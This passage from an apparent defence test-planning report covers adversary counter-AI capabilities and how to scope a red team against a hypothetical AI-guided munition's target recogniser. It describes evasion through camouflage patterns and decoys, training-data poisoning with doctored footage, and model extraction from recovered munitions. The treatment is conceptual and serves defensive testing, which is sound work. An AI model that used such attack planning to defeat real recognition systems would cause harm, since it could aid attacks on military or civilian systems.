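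Writing about an attack also doesn't prove that a program exists. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a Lieber Institute post on a West Point website, argued that the United States should covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' AI. 張's *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in Taiwan's naval journal about changes in Chinese wargaming, urged the navy to develop data pollution and tactical deception against the PLA's AI. A Chinese analyst who took either as proof of a program would be going well beyond the evidence. PLA Daily deserves somewhat more weight because the military controls it, but mainly as a guide to what officers are supposed to be thinking about.

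The passage on AI in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists Chinese investment in unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, help with decisions, cyber operations and information campaigns, but doesn't mention defeating an opponent's AI. The omission is weak evidence that no such work exists, because the passage is short and unclassified and mostly describes 2024, the year before the PLA Daily article appeared.

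The report's description of the PLA's "blue forces" is more useful to a tester. The PLA is building these professional units to copy the equipment, organisation and tactics of the US military so that other Chinese units can train against them. If a blue force had a reasonably accurate copy of American target recognition, the PLA could rehearse against it for years before a war.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

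The methods that PLA authors mention are ordinary university material. *人工智能安全* (冀), a set of Zhejiang University course slides on AI security, covers data poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model go wrong) and model theft. The slides include the familiar example, credited to Harvard's Belfer Center, of a road sign with small changes that make software misread it. They are civilian teaching material and contain nothing about military intentions, but they suggest that a Chinese program would have no trouble finding recruits who know the basics.

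Some published work is much closer to the munition's problem. At a 2022 conference, Wang Donghua and colleagues, including researchers from China's Academy of Military Science, presented a method called FCA. It uses a computer to design a pattern covering an entire vehicle, so that a detector would miss or misidentify the vehicle from many angles. Earlier designs often covered only part of the vehicle and failed when the camera moved. The team tested the pattern in a driving simulator and on a model car.

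In the same period, Lian Jiawei and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has long-standing ties to China's defence industry, worked on hiding aircraft from software that searches overhead images. Their research is relevant to munitions that circle above their targets, because a pattern that works at street level may fail from above.

The authors' nationality alone is weak evidence of a state program. Researchers at the University of Adelaide have published similar experiments on hiding cars from overhead detectors, and nobody takes that as evidence of an Australian weapons program. The Academy of Military Science, however, belongs to the PLA, so its researchers' involvement shows that people inside the Chinese military have the relevant skill and had permission to spend time on this work. It does not show whether anyone then tried the pattern on a real tank, in mud and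 at a kilometre's distance.

Published papers can also understate a program's success. A team that had beaten a real American recogniser would presumably not announce it at a conference, so the open papers may cover only the less sensitive work. A tester can still use them to name particular laboratories in a request to the intelligence agencies.

### What the PLA asks companies to sell it

The best public data on Chinese purchases come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. In September 2025, CSET began a new series with a study of who sells AI to the PLA, based on 2,857 award notices. CSET's *Letter from the Director* describes the aim as using the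 PLA's contracting records to assess what China will do next.

The largest and most relevant sample comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 25-fold difference in size across the three samples doesn't measure growth in Chinese activity, because requests are not contracts and the researchers collected the samples differently.

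Probasco and colleagues have no category for counter-AI, and they chose not to count requests by technique or military task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Their study therefore doesn't show how many of the 9,000 requests were for defeating an opponent's AI.

The lack of a category for defeating AI is weak evidence about what the PLA is buying. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out documents about developing or deploying AI, the hardware for it, or the data it needs. If a regiment ordered 500 printed nets to hide tanks from American software, the search would probably miss the order because it would be for cloth. The study also covers mainly command, communications, surveillance and targeting, leaves most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers, and excludes classified documents.

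Several PLA requests concern deception, mostly how to defend against it. The PLA asked for help in recognising camouflaged personnel and for software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. One request was for four deepfake detection models and three benchmark datasets. Others were for facial recognition that resists spoofing and algorithms to counteract enemy jamming.

These requests suggest that the PLA expects others to try to deceive its machines. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that AI might create weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. The requested work may also help the PLA learn to deceive other militaries' machines. Engineers who build a detector for camouflaged soldiers have to collect or make camouflage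 that defeats it, and they learn which kinds are hardest to see through.

The timetables may be the most useful finding for a test planner. Many requests gave the supplier three to six months. If the PLA bought countermeasures the same way, it could order and receive one between two scheduled updates of the munition's VOLT report. But the budgets were mostly small, Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects were trials, and they couldn't tell whether any produced something that worked. Readers can't easily check individual requests because the originals are no longer online and the authors withheld the citations.

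Chinese companies advertise products that could help defeat military AI. Defense One lists Huaqin Technology, which markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss, which offers full-size inflatable decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. RealAI sells software that automatically generates test cases to fool models. The company markets it for defensive use, but someone with a copy of an opponent's model could use a similar tool to attack it. These advertisements don't show that the PLA has bought any of the products.

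### Decoys in Chinese exercises

The PLA hasn't fought a war in decades, so exercises are the closest it has come to using counter-AI methods in the field. According to Defense One, in an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in Inner Mongolia, a Blue force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified as Red artillery. The strike appeared to succeed, but many of the targets were decoy guns and imitations of units' signatures. Firing had revealed Blue's positions, and more than half of its fire units had been destroyed by the time the exercise controllers called a halt.

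This is better evidence than an essay because troops carried out the deception with real equipment. However, the account of how it worked comes from the winning commander and doesn't explain what the AI did. The software may have labelled the decoys as guns. But dummy guns have long fooled human observers too, so it may have only sorted the reports while Blue's officers made the mistake.

Other Chinese training is about resisting deception. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets and made its operators tell them apart. Defense One presents both this exercise and the one at Zhurihe as part of China's preparation for counter-AI warfare, but a tester should record the drone exercise separately because it shows the PLA practising to see through decoys.

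### Decoys, jamming and adaptation in Ukraine

Russia has published less on counter-AI than China, but its forces have had years of practice against weapons that adapt. The war in Ukraine is the best public source on how long adaptation takes.

The clearest number is for a weapon that doesn't use machine learning, an American artillery shell called Excalibur that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and about 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after the Russians had adjusted their jamming. That May, the Washington Post, reporting on confidential Ukrainian assessments, also gave a rate below 10 percent but said the drop took months. The two accounts may differ because they measure from different starting dates.

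Ukraine adapted to jamming partly by giving its drones some ability to steer themselves. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software follows it through the last stretch of flight even if a jammer cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Russia used a simpler method, controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, which a radio jammer can't affect. Russian units were using these drones in combat by the second half of 2024, and Ukrainian units were using their own by early 2025, so Ukraine took roughly half a year to copy them.

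Jamming is a poor example of counter-AI in Ukraine, although articles about AI-guided drones often mention it. Jamming was one of the main reasons for putting AI on the drones. Once the software takes over guidance, an enemy has to hide the target, disguise it or put a physical barrier in the drone's way.

Russian troops have used nets, smoke and decoys, and from the spring of 2024 they drove some tanks under large sheds of sheet metal, which soldiers nicknamed turtle tanks. Most of these measures also work against human pilots, and the troops probably had human pilots in mind. But a tank inside a metal shed looks very little like the tanks in most training pictures, so it might defeat a recogniser by accident. A red team for the invented munition could include a turtle tank without having to show that Russian troops meant it to defeat machine learning.

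The best example of a measure aimed at software is the car tyres spread over the wings of parked Russian bombers, seen in satellite pictures from 2023. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small explosives. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

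Nobody has shown publicly how well the tyres worked. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several bomber bases with small drones, and its videos showed strikes on bombers that still had tyres on them. But human operators were steering the drones, at least while the connection held, so the attack provides little evidence about whether tyres confuse targeting software. The tyres are also visible from space, so Ukrainian engineers could photograph an old bomber with tyres on it and add the pictures to their training data.

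Nobody seems to have published a figure like Patt's six weeks for a target recogniser. The time could be longer, because Russia had understood GPS jamming for years but would have to learn how a new recogniser behaves. It could also be shorter, because soldiers can cover a turret with a tarpaulin the same day they hear it helps. The munition's test team could reasonably assume that crude countermeasures will appear within weeks of first use, but it would need better evidence to estimate when laboratory-designed ones would follow.

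Lessons from Ukraine may also reach China. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) cites a report in The Economist that PLA soldiers had undergone combat training at a Russian military complex. ISW, a Washington research group, thinks that the PLA probably wants to learn to operate where drones are everywhere, and that it will adapt Russian methods rather than copy them. The account doesn't mention AI, so it shows only a route by which counter-AI methods could reach China.

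### Confidence levels

Intelligence analysts keep the probability of a judgement separate from their confidence in it. When the Pentagon writes that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames, the phrase stands for a probability of 95 percent or more under Intelligence Community Directive 203. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is:

- High confidence generally means good information from several sources.
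- Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough quality or corroboration to go higher.
- Low confidence means scant, questionable or fragmentary information, or serious doubts about the sources.

Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts can judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement, which means it is more liable to change with new information.

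The table applies these levels to three claims, using public evidence alone. An analyst with classified material might well rate them differently.

| Claim | Confidence | What would change the rating most |
|---|---|---|
| PLA authors regard an opponent's AI as something to attack | High | Signs that the articles were written mainly to impress foreigners |
| Russia put tyres on its bombers to confuse image-matching software | Moderate | A Russian order or manual explaining the tyres |
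| China could now issue a covering that defeats the invented munition's recogniser | Low | A sample of the covering, tried against the recogniser |

The first claim gets a high rating because it is modest. Articles published several years apart and studies by different organisations support it. Photographs and a named official's explanation support the claim about the tyres, but another explanation is possible and the Russian side has not given its own. The last claim matters most to a tester, and it depends on combining a conference paper, some advertisements and an exercise report, none of which involved the weapon.

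### The case that these programs are immature

No public figure seems to exist for the staff or budget of a counter-AI program in China or Russia, and it isn't clear that either country runs such work as a single program. CSET estimated from the 2020 contracts that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that figure covers AI of all kinds and can't be divided to give a counter-AI share. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure even how far the PLA has put AI into its own forces. So any number of people or months in the munition's adversary profile will be an assumption.

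A sceptic can reasonably argue that the programs behind the articles are small or clumsy. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that the PLA is still developing its theory and doctrine for warfare with AI, and that its leaders know it has no recent combat experience. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, takes its title from Chinese officers' term for what a long peace does to an army. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on dozens of journal articles in which Chinese defence experts describe obstacles to making military AI work.

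*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND study, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examined whether militaries could use adversarial examples in real operations. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic papers imply, because an attacker needs to know a great deal about the target model and often has no practical way to deliver the attack. It also found that older, simpler methods of concealment are often cheaper and work as well.

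This is probably the sceptic's best argument, but it gives the munition's program office only limited comfort. If cheap concealment works as well as a pattern designed in a laboratory, the recogniser is vulnerable sooner and to more enemies, and even an immature program may be enough to defeat it. The argument does give the test team a reason to spend its first days on tarpaulins, decoys and sheet metal before trying anything more sophisticated.

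Chinese or Russian engineers would also need to know less in advance once the munition is in use, because they could study recovered ones. Before a war, they might have to guess how the recogniser works and practise on a substitute. How much they could learn from a recovered munition depends partly on the Army, for example on whether it encrypts the recogniser's parameters and designs the munition to erase them after a crash.

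China's inexperience in combat probably makes it harder for a brigade to put up netting correctly under fire and keep its decoys in believable places, but it has much less effect on engineers showing pictures to a captured camera. A program could therefore be good at finding the recogniser's weaknesses and poor at getting the results to its troops. A tester who asks only whether China's counter-AI work is "mature" would miss this difference.

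The thin public record is equally consistent with a serious program that hides its best work and with a few enthusiasts writing articles. Testers don't have to decide which explanation is right if they plan for both an enemy using the crude measures that troops have already used in Ukraine and an enemy with a captured munition and a competent laboratory. There is good evidence for the first enemy, but the public evidence for the second shows only interest and relevant skills.

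## Turning the threat assessment into a red-team scope

The munition's testers now have two enemies to prepare for: troops with tarpaulins and sheet metal, and a laboratory with a captured munition. Before the red team can start work, the testers must write a scope that sets out which attacks the team will try, what it will know beforehand, how long it will have and what it must leave alone. A careless scope can determine the result in advance, because a red team will rarely find a weakness in something it isn't allowed to touch.

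The Pentagon's cyber testers have the most developed public procedure for turning a threat assessment into a test scope. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in effect since February, assigns six scoping activities to the working group that plans a test. The group examines the requirements, reads the current threat assessments, maps the attack surface, helps identify the critical functions, assesses the risks to the mission and reviews earlier test results. It repeats these steps as the weapon and the threat change. Testers of an AI-enabled weapon can work in roughly the same order, but they have to adapt steps designed for computer networks.

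### What DOT&E expects in the plan

DOT&E's *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, from early 2025, requires operational test planners to review the VOLT report, obtain updated intelligence before the test, include an "advanced threat" for every system, and describe the validated threat in the test plan. In earlier guidance on test strategies, DOT&E (2018) told planners only to refer to available threat documents, such as DIA's capstone assessment of computer network operations, so a planner could have complied with a line of references.

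The update before the test partly solves the problem of the red team using a three-year-old threat module. Readers can use the description in the plan to compare what the intelligence agencies described with what the red team did.

The advanced threat is probably the most useful of the four, because a program office can no longer argue that its weapon needs testing only against a weak attacker. But each test needs a clear definition of "advanced." For the munition, the plan should list the advanced attacker's skills, including machine learning.

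OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), which the Navy's operational test agency wrote for its own staff, describes the guidebook as interim guidance until joint guidance for developmental and operational testing appears. The guidebook may therefore not last long in its current form. It covers cyber testing and doesn't replace the counter-AI requirement in DoD Manual 5000.101, so the munition's testers need both documents.

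### Finding the functions that depend on the recogniser

The testers start by listing each thing the munition has to do on its mission (launch, fly to the search area, find vehicles, choose one, and dive on it or break off). They then mark the steps that would go wrong if the recogniser did, which here are finding, choosing and breaking off.

For each marked step, they then ask how an enemy could benefit if it went wrong. The enemy might want the munition to miss a tank or hit a plywood decoy. It might also want the munition to hit a civilian lorry or an American vehicle, which could do more damage than a missed tank. A team that measures only missed tanks would not notice if an attack caused either of those strikes.

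The list also has to extend beyond the munition. The recogniser depends on the training pictures, the people who label them, the servers where the contractor trains it, and the tablet that loads new versions. In its cyber manual, the Department of War tells planners to consider poisoning of the training data or model parameters, altered analytics, and model extraction (stealing the model) when a system contains AI. DoD Manual 5000.101 doesn't name model extraction, so a tester who wants it in the plan can cite the cyber manual.

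The munition's test team should treat retraining the recogniser as opening a new way in for an attacker, because the retrained version may have new blind spots even if it runs on the same computer, with the same camera and data link. Otherwise, it would seem to qualify for a shortcut that is sensible in network testing. OPTEVFOR suggests that testers might leave an application out and do a smaller review if it runs in an environment that has already had a cyber test and opens no new way in.

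### Assessing the risk to the mission

A mission-based risk assessment ranks possible attacks by how likely they are and how much they would harm the mission. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires one to inform the scope of operational and live-fire testing, but does not prescribe a method. The cyber manual requires planners, at a minimum, to analyse the design and the paths an attacker could take through it, rate the risks for chosen missions, and hold a wargame with operators, design engineers, and people who can represent the attackers and defenders. Intelligence staff join if available.

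The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes one way to do this. An operational team talks through a mission while an opposing team, usually of four to eight people, explains how it would attack. A control team runs the exercise and keeps records. The participants score each attack from 1 to 5 on both its effect on the mission and its likelihood, then plot the two scores on a grid.

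The sample scale for mission effect is based partly on delay, from less than five minutes at the bottom to more than two and a half hours at the top. Delay is a poor measure for the munition, so the testers could give a 1 if the recogniser briefly loses a tank and finds it again, a 3 if half the munitions find no target, and a 5 if munitions dive on friendly or civilian vehicles.

The opposing team's membership also needs to change. The department suggests penetration testers, electronic-warfare testers and cryptography experts, but nobody who specialises in machine learning or camouflage. Without those specialists, the munition's exercise would probably produce mostly attacks on the tablet. The Army should add a researcher who has attacked image recognisers and a sergeant who has spent years hiding tanks.

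Likelihood is harder to score. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a briefing on cyber testing, uses a fictional dispatch system for emergency vehicles as an example. It gives each way into the system two ratings out of five, one for the technical feasibility of the attack and one for threat, meaning how capable the adversary is of carrying it out. The USB ports on the system's terminals get a 4 for threat because the adversary is good at attacks through removable media, but only a 1 for feasibility because engineers have disabled the ports and filled them with epoxy. The software supply chain gets a 5 for both.

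Keeping the two ratings separate shows whether a low priority comes from the engineering or the intelligence. Counter-AI attacks will often be the reverse of the USB port case, in that the attack looks feasible but there is almost no intelligence about who could carry it out. If the testers give printed netting a 1 for threat because no report mentions it, the threat will look low when it is actually unknown. They would do better to write "unknown", and to test the netting anyway if its possible effect on the mission is serious.

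According to the Department of War guide, intelligence staff often can't supply threat intelligence that fits the system, so participants concentrate on what an attacker could target to damage the mission rather than on what analysts think a particular adversary is targeting. A working group can bring in validated threat information or assume a highly capable adversary with expert knowledge of the system.

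The exercise is only a discussion, and OPTEVFOR warns its staff not to substitute it for a real test. The cyber manual tells planners that risk assessments should "inform, and not limit, future testing."

### Writing the adversary profile

Next, the testers write the adversary profile, a statement of who the red team is pretending to be. It covers the enemy's goals, knowledge, access, skills, resources and time. For the laboratory in the munition's case, an invented profile might read:

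- **Goals:** make the recogniser miss the army's main tank at 1,000 metres.
- **Knowledge:** published research on image recognition, but nothing from inside the contractor.
- **Access:** three working munitions, recovered from the battlefield.
- **Skills:** machine learning, optics, and the design of military camouflage.
- **Resources:** a computing cluster, a textile printer and a dozen tanks to practise on.
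- **Time:** 40 specialists for 50 weeks, or 2,000 person-weeks (a person-week is one person working for one week).

The testers should note the source of each entry beside it. The entry on recovered munitions might come from an intelligence report, and the one on skills from the laboratory's publications. The 40 specialists and 50 weeks would be labeled as an assumption, because readers soon start to take a precise number in an official document for a finding.

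If an entry is weak, the program's analyst can ask the intelligence agencies for help. The Department of War guide advises planners to file the request early and to describe the system's technology, architecture and mission, since the agency analyst who receives it may not know how the weapon works. For the munition, the request would describe the camera, the type of model and the vehicles it has to recognise.

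### Choosing attack paths with ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

A threat assessment may establish that a laboratory studies captured munitions but not how the laboratory would use them to defeat a recogniser. Two public references help to supply that detail.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that it last revised in 2025. The taxonomy has three main classes of attack on models that classify or predict: evasion, poisoning and privacy. Model extraction (stealing a model) comes under privacy. NIST also sorts attacks by stage (training or use) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, "black-box" if they have almost none, and "gray-box" if they have something in between.

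In these categories, the laboratory is a black-box attacker because it can query the recogniser but can't see its parameters, or a gray-box attacker if it has worked out part of the design. It wants the recogniser to give wrong answers while the munition is in use, which points to evasion. Because it can query the recogniser for months, it might first build a copy to practise on. Neither method appears in the intelligence report, but the testers can infer both from its findings about the laboratory's access.

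ATLAS, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists the steps of an attack in order, from reconnaissance and gaining access to a model, through preparing the attack, to the final effect. It follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of methods for breaking into networks. The red team can use ATLAS to check that an attack path is complete. For example, a plan that goes straight from "captured munition" to "netting on the range" leaves out the preparation, where most of the laboratory's effort would go.

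The testers then compare each possible path with the profile and drop those that need access, skills or time the enemy lacks. They rank the rest by the scores from the risk assessment.

Neither reference is threat intelligence. MITRE collects both real incidents and researchers' demonstrations, and many of the cases involve commercial software and online services, which are very different from battlefield targets. Some cases do involve physical methods, such as one in which MITRE's own red team used physical countermeasures to evade a face-identification system. But putting a tarpaulin over a turret is hardly a machine-learning attack, and a team that picked its methods only from these references could easily overlook it. The testers have to add the crude measures used in Ukraine themselves.

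### Rules of engagement and exclusions

The system's owner and the red team then agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the team may do. The cyber manual requires a readiness review before a developmental test to evaluate this agreement, including the approved lists of targets the team may and may not attack. The plan must also define how freely the team can move within the system and adapt as it learns.

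For the munition, the rules might let the team query the recogniser without limit, cover and disguise any vehicle on the range, and train its own copies of the model. They might forbid the team to touch the contractor's live servers or fly with live warheads. If a ban prevents the team from gaining some access itself, the test director can grant that access through a simulated event, called a white card.

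Freedom to adapt is important in counter-AI red teaming. If the rules list six approved patterns for the netting, the team can't use what it learns from the first flight to improve the netting for the second. It would test those six patterns but wouldn't imitate an adversary that adapts.

Every scope leaves something out. Good reasons include safety, the law, a lack of authority over someone else's network, and coverage by another test. But the Department of War manual forbids planners to exclude a component because it has unfixed weaknesses or because they know it will fail, and it forbids the test team to change its plan later for the same reasons. If the team departs from the plan during the test, it must record the change, the new conditions and the reason.

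The munition's testers could keep a similar record of everything they exclude at the start, naming who decided and noting which way each exclusion probably shifts the result. In the table-top guide's Mordor example, the planners leave out air traffic control and assume that all satellite links are fully operational. The assumption about the links keeps the exercise manageable but favours the drones, because a capable enemy would probably try to jam those links, and a reader can't tell this from the final score alone.

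### The munition's scope in a table

The table applies the procedure to five invented threat statements. Each row starts with what the intelligence agencies might report and ends with what the red team would do and leave out.

| Threat statement | Inference | Adversary profile | Test condition | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured brigades carry nets, tarpaulins and sheet metal | Crews will cover their tanks within weeks of meeting the munition | Tank crew with no knowledge of the recogniser, materials at hand and one day | Munitions search for covered tanks among decoys, by day and at dusk | Smoke, because range safety staff forbid it near the flight path |
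| The adversary sends recovered foreign munitions to a state laboratory | The laboratory will study this munition too | 40 specialists for 50 weeks, with working munitions but no parameters | Red team queries a munition, then tries its best covering on the range | Breaking the encryption on the munition's memory, which a hardware team tests separately |
| Its intelligence services have stolen files from American defence contractors | It may obtain the recogniser itself | The same laboratory, with the parameters and training pictures | Red team receives both and designs new coverings | The theft, because the team has no authority over the contractor's network |
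| It releases staged footage of its vehicles | The contractor may train on doctored pictures | Media unit that knows the contractor's public sources and has six months | Red team doctors a copy of the training set, and engineers train a trial recogniser on it | The live training set, because the Army needs it for production |
| Its truck-mounted jammers have a range of 30 kilometres | Soldiers may lose the link and be unable to correct the recogniser | Electronic-warfare company with no knowledge of the recogniser | Half the flights against covered tanks take place without a data link | Jamming by itself, which the electronic-warfare test covers |

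Some inferences are stronger than others. If brigades carry tarpaulins, their crews probably use them. It is much less certain that thieves who stole a contractor's files got the recogniser, since they may have taken only payroll records. The testers should write each inference down so that an intelligence analyst can object to it before the test.

Giving the red team the training pictures also covers extraction as DOT&E defines it, and lets the team concentrate on vehicles and angles the contractor never photographed.

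The jamming flights test a combination that separate tests could miss. Electronic-warfare testers might find that the munition carries on safely without its link, and counter-AI testers might find that soldiers usually notice when the recogniser picks a decoy. Even if both are right, the munition could still fail against an enemy who used decoys and jammers together.

The ban on smoke is the most worrying exclusion. Russian troops already use smoke, so leaving it out probably makes the munition look better than it is. The testers could add smoke to recorded video and run the recogniser on that, although they would learn less than from a flight.

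### Scoping to the assessed enemy

The table includes both an enemy whose capabilities match the threat assessment and one that has somehow obtained the recogniser's parameters. Testers disagree about which should determine the red team's scope.

One reason to limit the red team's scope to the assessed enemy is that researchers have often studied attacks nobody would need. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) examined the common assumption that an attacker must keep changes to an image too small for a person to see. They looked for realistic situations that would impose this limit and found no convincing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. They argued that researchers should start from what a plausible attacker wants and can do.

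Evidence from working systems supports the same conclusion. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson, Dambra and colleagues examined phishing pages that a commercial machine-learning detector had trouble with. The criminals had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, rather than the mathematical optimisation that dominates the research literature.

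Red teams are scarce, and a month spent on an attack that no enemy will use takes time away from testing likelier ones, such as tarpaulins. A program manager can also fairly ask why the Army should pay to fix a weakness that nobody will exploit.

These are good arguments against starting with exotic attacks, but they are weaker support for limiting the scope to the assessed threat. Phishing criminals want cheap methods that work on many victims, and they can move on when one detector blocks them. A state at war may be willing to spend a year finding a way to attack one particular munition. Apruzzese and colleagues could also study only attacks that someone had noticed.

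Gilmer and colleagues' argument widens the scope in one respect. An enemy who doesn't need to hide changes to a tank can use sheet metal, paint, decoys and anything else that fits on it. A laboratory test that only makes tiny changes to pixels would miss all of these.

The bigger weakness is that the threat assessment may be out of date or may not cover the recogniser. A red team that scopes strictly to the VOLT report won't test any threat the report omits. If the team then finds no problems, that result looks like evidence that the omitted threats don't matter.

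### Scoping to an enemy who knows the system

The other tradition began with military codes. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Security engineers still assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and they rely only on the secrecy of the key.

The principle suits a loitering munition well, because the enemy can recover a copy of the model from any munition that fails to explode. Models can also leak through hacked contractors, careless exports or a dishonest employee. Before the Army buys 4,000 of these munitions, it should know whether the recogniser is safe only while its parameters stay secret.

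The munition is more vulnerable than Kerckhoffs's cipher. Soldiers who lose a codebook can change the key, but the recogniser has no key to change. Every munition carries the same parameters. Retraining may take months, and it might not help much, since researchers have often found that a pattern designed to fool one model also fools others trained on similar pictures.

Machine-learning researchers also have reason to assume an informed attacker. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who has studied how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got round all 13 of the published defences it examined, which protected image classifiers and other models. The inventors of these defences had tried adaptive attacks of their own and reported that the defences held, but outsiders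 who studied each defence closely were able to break it.

This is strong evidence that a failed attack by a hurried or friendly team proves little. But the researchers worked on digital inputs, which they could control exactly. Their attacks didn't have to work after being printed on cloth, stretched over a tank and exposed to rain.

A worst-case test can also be too hard to be useful. A competent team with full knowledge of an ordinary recogniser and control over every pixel will nearly always fool it. The good munition and the bad one would both fail, and the Army would have spent a lot of money without learning which to buy.

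Much of the disagreement goes away if testers separate what the enemy knows from what the enemy can physically do. Knowledge can leak suddenly and unnoticed, so testers can reasonably assume the worst about what the enemy knows. Physical limits are much more stable, since a tank crew will still have to fit its covering in the dark, drive through trees with it and see out. Testers can therefore give the red team the recogniser's parameters while requiring every attack to work on a real vehicle outdoors.

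### How banks handle the same choice

Financial regulators have used threat assessments to scope red teams for more than a decade. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a framework that national authorities can adopt. Under both, a bank identifies its critical functions, and specialists write a report on who might attack them and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems, without most of the staff knowing.

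The European Union requires the financial firms that its authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years. Its 2025 technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, require the active red-team phase to last at least 12 weeks. DoD Manual 5000.101 sets no minimum length for counter-AI testing.

The Army could usefully copy the idea of a minimum test length that the program manager can't lower, but banks' use of twelve weeks doesn't make that the right minimum for the munition. Much of the time in a bank test is taken up by intruders moving slowly through the network to avoid detection. A team querying a captured camera on a workbench doesn't have to hide, but it may need weeks to print, fit and fly each new covering.

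The banks' threat reports can also describe methods that attackers used last month, because criminals and hostile states attack banks every day, but nobody has attacked the munition yet. If bank regulators thought that even such good information might miss something, weapon testers have more reason to worry.

The EU standards call for at least three attack scenarios and allow one of them to depart from the threat report and use a forward-looking, even fictitious, threat. The bank's other scenarios stay tied to the intelligence, so the test isn't entirely speculative.

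### A scope in two tiers

The munition's testers could divide their scope in a similar way. The first tier would cover the assessed enemy: the tank crews, the jammers and the laboratory with captured munitions in the table. The second would cover an enemy whose inside knowledge or access no intelligence report has confirmed, and would include the stolen parameters and the doctored training pictures. Official guidance supports both tiers. The cyber manual tells developmental testers to account for an adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action", and DOT&E wants an advanced threat in every cyber test.

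If one team does both tiers, it has to finish the first before it receives the parameters. People can't forget parameters they have studied, so the team would otherwise perform far better than the laboratory it is imitating, which has no inside knowledge. A second team would avoid this problem, if the Army could find one.

The plan should also reserve a fixed share of time for the second tier. When flights are cancelled or tests overrun, this tier is the easiest to drop because it has no validated threat behind it. Dropping it would limit the test to the assessed threat.

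The report should keep the two results separate, because an average of them would not describe any enemy. Suppose the munition recognises 80 percent of covered tanks against the assessed laboratory, but only 35 percent once the red team has the parameters. The Army can use the difference to estimate roughly how much the munition depends on keeping its recogniser secret, and so how much to spend on encryption, on erasing the memory after a crash and on being able to retrain quickly.

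Some discoveries will also need to move between tiers. The team might use the parameters to design an elaborate pattern and then find that two stripes of ordinary white paint work almost as well. A tank crew could discover that by accident, so the testers should repeat the flights with striped tanks as part of the first tier. The program's analyst should also ask the intelligence agencies whether anyone has seen such stripes.

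## Building and validating a stand-in for the adversary

The munition's scope includes a tank crew, a jamming company and a state laboratory, and the Army has to find or build a stand-in for each. Testers call this a surrogate, which can be hardware, software or a team that represents an enemy capability during a test. Somebody has to check how closely each surrogate resembles the original, because a weak one makes the munition look better than it is, and an unrealistically strong one might lead the Army to reject a useful weapon.

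The Pentagon has a well-developed procedure for building and validating stand-ins for an adversary's radars, missiles and jammers. The procedure is much harder to apply to a team of people in a laboratory.

### From an intelligence report to an accredited surrogate

The best surrogate is the real equipment. If the intelligence agencies can obtain an enemy jammer, testers can fly the munition past it, or engineers can take it apart and build copies. The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), the joint DOT&E and DIA office that helped revise VOLT reports, supplies a ranked list of the foreign equipment that upcoming tests need. According to DOT&E, when nobody can obtain an item, TETRA provides intelligence on its characteristics for engineers to work from.

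Engineers first verify the surrogate, confirming that it works as designed. Validation compares it with what the intelligence agencies know about the real system. Certification is an official statement that the comparison is sound and that the remaining differences are on record. Finally, the organisation running the test accredits the surrogate, accepting it for a particular use despite those differences.

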